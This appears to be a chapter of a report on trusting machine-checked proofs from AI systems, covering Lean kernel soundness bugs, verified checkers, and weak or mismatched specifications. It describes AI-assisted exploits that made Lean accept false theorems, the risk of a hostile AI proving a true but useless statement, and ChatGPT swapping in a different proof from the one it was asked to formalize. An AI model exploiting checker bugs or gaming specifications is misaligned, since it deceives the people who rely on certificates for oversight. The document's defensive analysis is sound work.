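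Rounding errors sometimes lead verifiers to wrong conclusions. When that happens, the check fails for that case and the user gets a warning. One question about a drone may have caused such an error. The checker also needs scrutiny because, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, the program that checks Marabou's proofs is part of Marabou.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

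Marabou's certificates treat a network as a large collection of neurons and use no explanation of how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

The team trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each had one layer with only an attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each input number gets. The team found that the networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copied the number with the most weight.

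They turned this explanation into proofs that a network's accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is at least a certain percentage. Each proof consists of a general theorem that a particular calculation never overestimates a network's accuracy, and a record of that calculation on the network's weights. The record is much longer than the theorem, so the team measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 proof strategies.

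| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst for each group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations | about 2 million | 28.3% |

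The calculation in the second row works because of how attention combines numbers. For the input 12, 50, 7, 30, the network's answer depends on the last number, the largest number and how much the other numbers interfere. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on every simplified version of the input, such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30, then it is right on the original too. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

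The strategies in the last two rows use more of the explanation but prove weaker bounds. Wherever the explanation is only approximate, the proof must assume the worst case for the unexplained part. The final approximations also saved hardly any work at this network size, although some would save more in larger networks. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so the explanation has to be accurate as well as simple.

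The team also estimated how many features of a network each proof strategy leaves unexplained. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, though this correlation comes from one toy task. The finding is still relevant to AI systems that write proofs, because a system that understood a network's algorithm could give users a much shorter calculation to check. Users wouldn't have to trust the system's explanation of the network, since a mistaken one would only weaken the bound.

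*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later studies that use the method, from 2024 and 2025. It treats compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of how a network produces its outputs. A tight bound is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof is evidence that it is simple.

An accuracy bound is an average, so it doesn't rule out deliberate misbehaviour on a few rare inputs. A network with a proven accuracy of 95.3 percent could give wrong answers on as many as 790,000 inputs, although the networks got only about 13,000 wrong on average.

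Gross and colleagues regard accumulating errors as the main obstacle for larger networks. Suppose ten parts of a network could each be off by 10 percent. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all ten going in the same direction, which multiplies the result by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Even in the one-layer networks, approximating each matrix in the attention calculation separately gave worst-case errors far larger than the real ones, which made the bound useless. The team suggests replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how errors typically combine. Arguments based on such estimates could be much shorter, but they would guarantee nothing about a network whose errors compound on the inputs that matter.

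## Trusting the checker and the statement it checks

A certificate protects its recipient only if the checker is sound and the statement it checks is the one people intended. In 2026 researchers, often with AI help, found ways to make Lean's kernel accept false theorems, and AI companies published formal proofs faster than anyone could read the statements being proved.

### Defects in Lean's kernel

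Carneiro recalls that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its whole release history. The Lean 4 kernel added features, including fast arithmetic on very large numbers and nested inductive types, and these introduced some bugs. An inductive type is a kind of data that a programmer defines by listing the ways to build it. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a list. A nested inductive type uses itself inside another type, like a family tree made of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel translates nested definitions into simpler ones before using them, which takes a lot of bookkeeping.

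On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that contained a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the proof, but it was worthless because it relied on Lean's kernel failing to make a check on some nested types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that is never true. Anything follows from `False`, so the kernel could have accepted any proposition as a theorem.

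In his postmortem of 1 August, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura writes that the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug. He calls it an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's logic.

Lean (2026) had fixed another soundness bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21 August release made the kernel reject another group of inductive definitions that could escape its checks, and Lean urged everyone to upgrade. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the hunt for kernel bugs. According to the 14 September notes, Lean fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI, though this count may include some of the earlier bugs.

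Lean's list of kernel fixes divides the soundness bugs into two groups. Some can be exploited only if the prover's code runs in the same process as the kernel, as it does when a recipient builds a source file. Hulin's bug was one of these, so it didn't affect recipients who used the recommended comparison tool. Others, like the one behind the Collatz file, can also be exploited through an export file, so the official kernel alone doesn't protect a recipient from them.

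Kumar's disproof is the only published proof reported in these accounts to depend on a kernel defect. Others may exist, but anyone can test a particular proof by running up-to-date checkers on its export file, as the Lean community did for the Riemann proof.

The security firm Trail of Bits found a different kind of defect while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem. One of Lean's low-level text functions gave different answers in its compiled form and its logical definition, and that contradiction is enough to prove any statement. Lean's developers opened a fix for the memory-safety part of the defect about 90 minutes after the report and merged it within about three hours. They fixed the mismatch itself five days later.

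The proof relied on compiled code, so this wasn't a kernel bug. Lean treats the compiled program's answer as an extra axiom, which appears when a user lists the theorem's axioms. Most Lean proofs need only three standard axioms, so a recipient can reject any proof that uses others.

### What a second kernel adds

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the usual argument for having several kernels, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good argument when faulty proofs are accepted by accident. If each of two kernels accepted one faulty proof in a million, and their bugs were unrelated, about one faulty proof in a trillion would get past both.

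An attacker can get past two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each. Kumar's file did this, passing a week-old version of nanoda as well as the official kernel. Nanoda made the check that the kernel missed, but that version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developer had fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that AI models had become good enough to find such bugs. Lean now advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well.

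A second kernel therefore makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs a bug in each, but not impossible. The number of kernels also doesn't show how independent they are. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. The bug behind the Collatz file was present in both.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It ranks them by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject and by speed. In the current round, the official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs, but nine checkers, most of them experiments, accept at least one, and the worst accepts six. A perfect score shows only that a checker avoids mistakes someone has already thought of, and Lean Kernel Arena invites people to contribute more proofs that checkers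 should reject.

The `lake check` command deals with both groups of bugs because it keeps the prover's code away from the kernel and has a stricter mode that adds other kernels and a copy of the official kernel with a hardened memory system. If something corrupts the memory, this copy stops instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

Breitner reports that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had. He works on Lean's kernels and was following the bugs closely, so his remark is good evidence that unprompted attacks weren't common in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what agents will do later, or what they would do with a stronger reason to cheat. A successful attack might also go unnoticed. Agents have found real bugs when asked to, so they already have the ability. People who demand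 proofs because they don't trust an AI system can't assume it won't attack the checker.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Carneiro lists three defences against soundness bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing helps least because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. Verification would rule out such bugs in advance. In 2026, Breitner's con-leche became the first Lean checker written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent.

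Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, as de Moura explains, though Breitner had to supervise the work closely. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to forbid AI systems from writing proof checkers. Con-leche breaks that rule, but it comes with a proof, which is the justification they gave for accepting other AI-written programs.

The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. In the model, each type stands for a set and each object of that type for a member of the set. A true proposition stands for a set with one member, and a false one stands for the empty set. The theorem `and_swap`, for example, turns a member of the set for "*p* and *q*" into a member of the set for "*q* and *p*". If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the proof would stand for a member of the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche never accepts such a proof.

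The guarantee depends on several things.

- The set theory must itself be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency, so a proof of this kind has to assume something. Carneiro's earlier model used the standard axioms of set theory plus some about very large sets.
- The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The arena uses con-leche's own file as one of its tests, and many other kernels accept it too.
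- The theorem has to describe the program that runs, and con-leche runs only after Lean's compiler has translated it. A bug in the compiler, or in the runtime code that handles memory and large numbers, could make the running program behave differently.

The last problem led to con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's algorithm. A file that passes both checkers could still be unsound if Lean's compiler and the Rust compiler had matching bugs, but de Moura considers this very unlikely.

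Verification did not make con-leche slower than the official kernel. De Moura reports that it uses 69% as many instructions as the kernel to check Mathlib. In the arena, con-leche takes about half as long as the kernel, and con-ron takes less than a third as long. However, the fastest unverified checker, nano-lean, is about 16 times faster than con-leche, so users may still be tempted to use it instead of a verified one. Con-leche also declines nine of the arena's tests, including six valid proofs, because it doesn't support every feature. Declining is safe but means that some correct proofs need another checker.

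Carneiro is working to verify lean4lean. Because lean4lean follows the C++ kernel closely, much of a proof about it would also apply to the algorithm that most Lean users rely on. De Moura expected the proof within months, and Breitner mentions rumours that AI has finished the underlying theory but that nobody has published it. The theory is easy to get wrong by hand. Carneiro found an error in a lemma in his earlier work on Lean's type system, though Lean's soundness doesn't depend on that lemma.

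### Buzzard's four questions

Even if every checker is sound, a reader still needs to know what a given Lean file establishes. In November 2026 Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a file, particularly one written by AI. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* summarises them.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
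3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can answer the last three questions, using the comparison tool, the list of axioms and the kernels already mentioned, so only the first needs a person. Buzzard illustrates the first question with a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is equivalent to the following.

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
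  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers, which includes 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition because defining a statement doesn't assert that it's true, but no sound checker will accept a proof of it.

The opposite mistake, a statement that claims too little, is more dangerous because a checker can't catch it the way it catches a false statement that claims too much. If someone corrected the zeros but typed `n > 3` instead of `n ≥ 3`, the statement would be true, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would prove it. The file would compile and pass every kernel, but the theorem wouldn't cover cubes.

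The first question was easy for the Riemann Hypothesis because Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib. The question is harder for the Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups, which need thousands of lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. According to Xena, the file with Axiom's statement of the classification imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. Many of the roughly 5,600 lines that matter define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that don't belong to any infinite family.

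Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom has proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a list, so if a typing error turned one sporadic group into something else, the real group would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and nobody could have proved it. But the argument doesn't protect against a list that is too broad. If one faulty definition happened to include every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove but uninformative.

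Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published the formalizations before some were complete. He has no reason to think the remaining files would fail his tests, but nobody has run them all. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error, so a partial formal proof may still be better than none.

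### The Navier–Stokes formalization

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct, because the two are different proofs.

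They begin with a much simpler case, proving that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They give ChatGPT a wrong proof that relies on the first factorization below and ask it to write that argument in Lean.

```
wrong:   (x − 1)(x + 1)²       at x = 0 this is −1
right:   (x − 1)²(x + 1)       at x = 0 this is  1
```

ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factorization. The theorem was true, but the written proof was wrong, so anyone who took the Lean file as a check of the written argument would have been misled.

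In OpenAI's proof, one mismatch concerns an estimate for the solution of an equation on a two-dimensional surface. The paper claims to control the first *m* derivatives of the solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorems need *m* + 5. Both arguments split the input into waves and count powers of the frequency. A smoother input has weaker high-frequency waves, and each extra derivative makes them decay by one more power of the frequency.

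```

paper     Lean
powers of decay from the input           m + 4     m + 5
used up by m derivatives of the output  −m        −m
used up by solving the equation         −1        −1
left over                                3         4
```

In two dimensions, the waves have a finite sum if more than two powers are left. Three are enough, so the paper's estimate looks right as well, but Lean checked a different one. The second mismatch is larger, because the Lean version of a bound on the effect of pressure contains an extra quantity and has a different proof, which makes the two versions hard to compare.

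Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They object that people may trust the paper's intermediate results because a related file compiled. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the general problem, so it doesn't prevent someone from confirming that a particular translation is faithful.

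Neither OpenAI nor Lean's developers appear to have published a direct reply. The closest is an October interview with de Moura in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. He said that community members had checked the Navier–Stokes proof with verifiers they built themselves, and that the remaining distrust was mainly about the ethics of AI companies. This answers the worry about kernel bugs, but not the argument about mismatched proofs. The magazine also notes that mathematicians are still discussing whether the theorem answers the original question, which was Buzzard's first question.

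A host that runs AI-written code is in a better position than a reader of OpenAI's paper, because the host only needs the theorem to be true and to state the right property. It doesn't matter to the host if the AI system's explanation uses different reasoning from the formal proof. The explanation matters when someone acts on it. Suppose an AI system proves that a pump controller is safe and adds a summary attributing its safety to a certain valve limit. If the formal proof relied on something else, an engineer who changes that other part because the summary didn't mention it could make the pump unsafe. The engineer should ask for a new proof of the changed design.

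Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects to certificates on broader grounds. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this an appeal to authority because he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has convinced himself. This is a serious loss in mathematics, where people want to understand why something holds, but it matters less to someone who only wants to run a packet filter.

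### Specifications that are weak, wrong or empty

Software specifications can go wrong in the same ways as mathematical statements. Here is the earlier sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, written in Lean, where `[]` is the empty list.

```
def Sorted (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_sorted (l : List Nat) : Sorted (sort l) :=
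  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line specifies that each item is no greater than any later one, and the proof is the library fact that an empty list is sorted. Every kernel will accept this proof. The specification is *weak* because it allows outputs that nobody wants.

Also requiring the output to contain the same values as the input helps, but it isn't enough. The table shows which outputs each version of the specification allows for the input 3, 1, 3.

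| Specification | 1, 3, 3 | empty list | 1, 3 | 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | allowed | allowed | allowed | ruled out |
| Sorted, and each value in one list is also in the other | allowed | ruled out | allowed | ruled out |
| Sorted, and a rearrangement of the input | allowed | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Only the last version describes sorting. The middle version lets a program drop duplicates, which would be a serious fault in a list of payments.

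A table like this can also be used to find weak specifications. People list correct and wrong outputs and check that the specification allows the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, automated this for 164 small programming tasks. The correct outputs, about 756 per task on average, came from existing tests. To get wrong outputs, the team made small changes to a correct program, such as swapping one operator for another, and kept ten cases per task where the changed program gave a different answer. A language model then tried to prove in Rocq that the specification allowed each output. If it succeeded for a wrong output, the specification was too weak.

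Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with specifications that passed for 46 of the 164 tasks (28 percent). DeepSeek-V3.1 managed about 1 percent. These scores understate the quality of the specifications, because a missing proof counted against a specification even if it was right. When the team ran the first half of the test on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model could complete the proofs for only 50 tasks. The test can also pass a flawed specification, because the ten wrong outputs may not include one that exposes the flaw. For example, lists with no repeated values would never expose the problem with the middle specification above.

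For tasks with a single correct answer, a stronger method is to require the prover to prove, without examples, that the specification allows only one output for each input. For sorting, suppose two sorted lists are both rearrangements of the input. Each must start with the smallest item, so their first items are equal. The same argument applies to the remaining items, so the two lists are identical. The weaker specifications fail this test. The first, for example, allows both 1, 3, 3 and the empty list. The proof doesn't show that the single output is the one people wanted, so at least a few correct examples are still needed. The method also doesn't suit tasks with many acceptable answers, such as finding any route under ten kilometres.

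A *wrong* specification requires something other than what was intended, such as a list in descending order instead of ascending. Checking it against one correct output, such as 1, 3, 3, is enough to reveal the error, because the specification rejects it.

An *empty* specification constrains nothing, usually because its precondition can never hold. For example, one person specifying a room-booking program might add the precondition that bookings start after 18:00, because the program is for evening events, and another might add that they start before 17:00, because the building closes early. No booking satisfies both, so every program meets the specification, including one that deletes the calendar. Requiring the prover to supply one input that meets the precondition prevents this.

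Even with a good specification, a proof covers only what the specification mentions. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes random testing of a compression library written and verified in Lean. The tests found two bugs, one of them in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was in the library's code for reading archive files, which used a size written in the file without checking it, so a malicious file could make the program fail. The proofs covered neither piece of code, so the bugs did not contradict any theorem.

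### How much people have to read

As with Cedar, the human work grows with the size of the statement and its definitions, not the proof. If a careful expert reads 50 lines of Lean an hour, the more than 10,000 lines behind the statement of the Hodge conjecture would take at least 200 hours, or five working weeks, and the definitions for the finite simple groups would take about three weeks. Nobody has to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, which would take about 170 working years.

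Thousands of theorems rely on the same definitions in Mathlib, so experts have to vet those only once. A prover can make unfamiliar definitions easier to trust by proving simple facts about them, though this catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for. For example, the smallest sporadic group has exactly 7,920 elements. A proof that the group defined in the file has that many would rule out most typing errors in its definition, and a reader would need to read only one line.

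For software, the recipient has to read the requirements and the definitions of anything outside the program that they mention, such as a file system or a network, but not the program itself. Given a proof that `sort` returns a sorted rearrangement of its input, the recipient doesn't need to read the body of `sort`, provided the program that runs is the one in the theorem. The amount of reading grows with what the software is supposed to do. A sorting function needs two short definitions, a compiler needs a formal description of two programming languages, and a large business application may have hundreds of requirements, with more added for each new feature.

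An AI system could also write the requirements, but people could then easily accept them without reading them, which would remove the protection. Many of Claude's specifications failed the SWE-Proof audit even though Claude wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A hostile system that writes both the statement and the proof doesn't need a bug in the kernel, because it can prove a statement that is true but useless.
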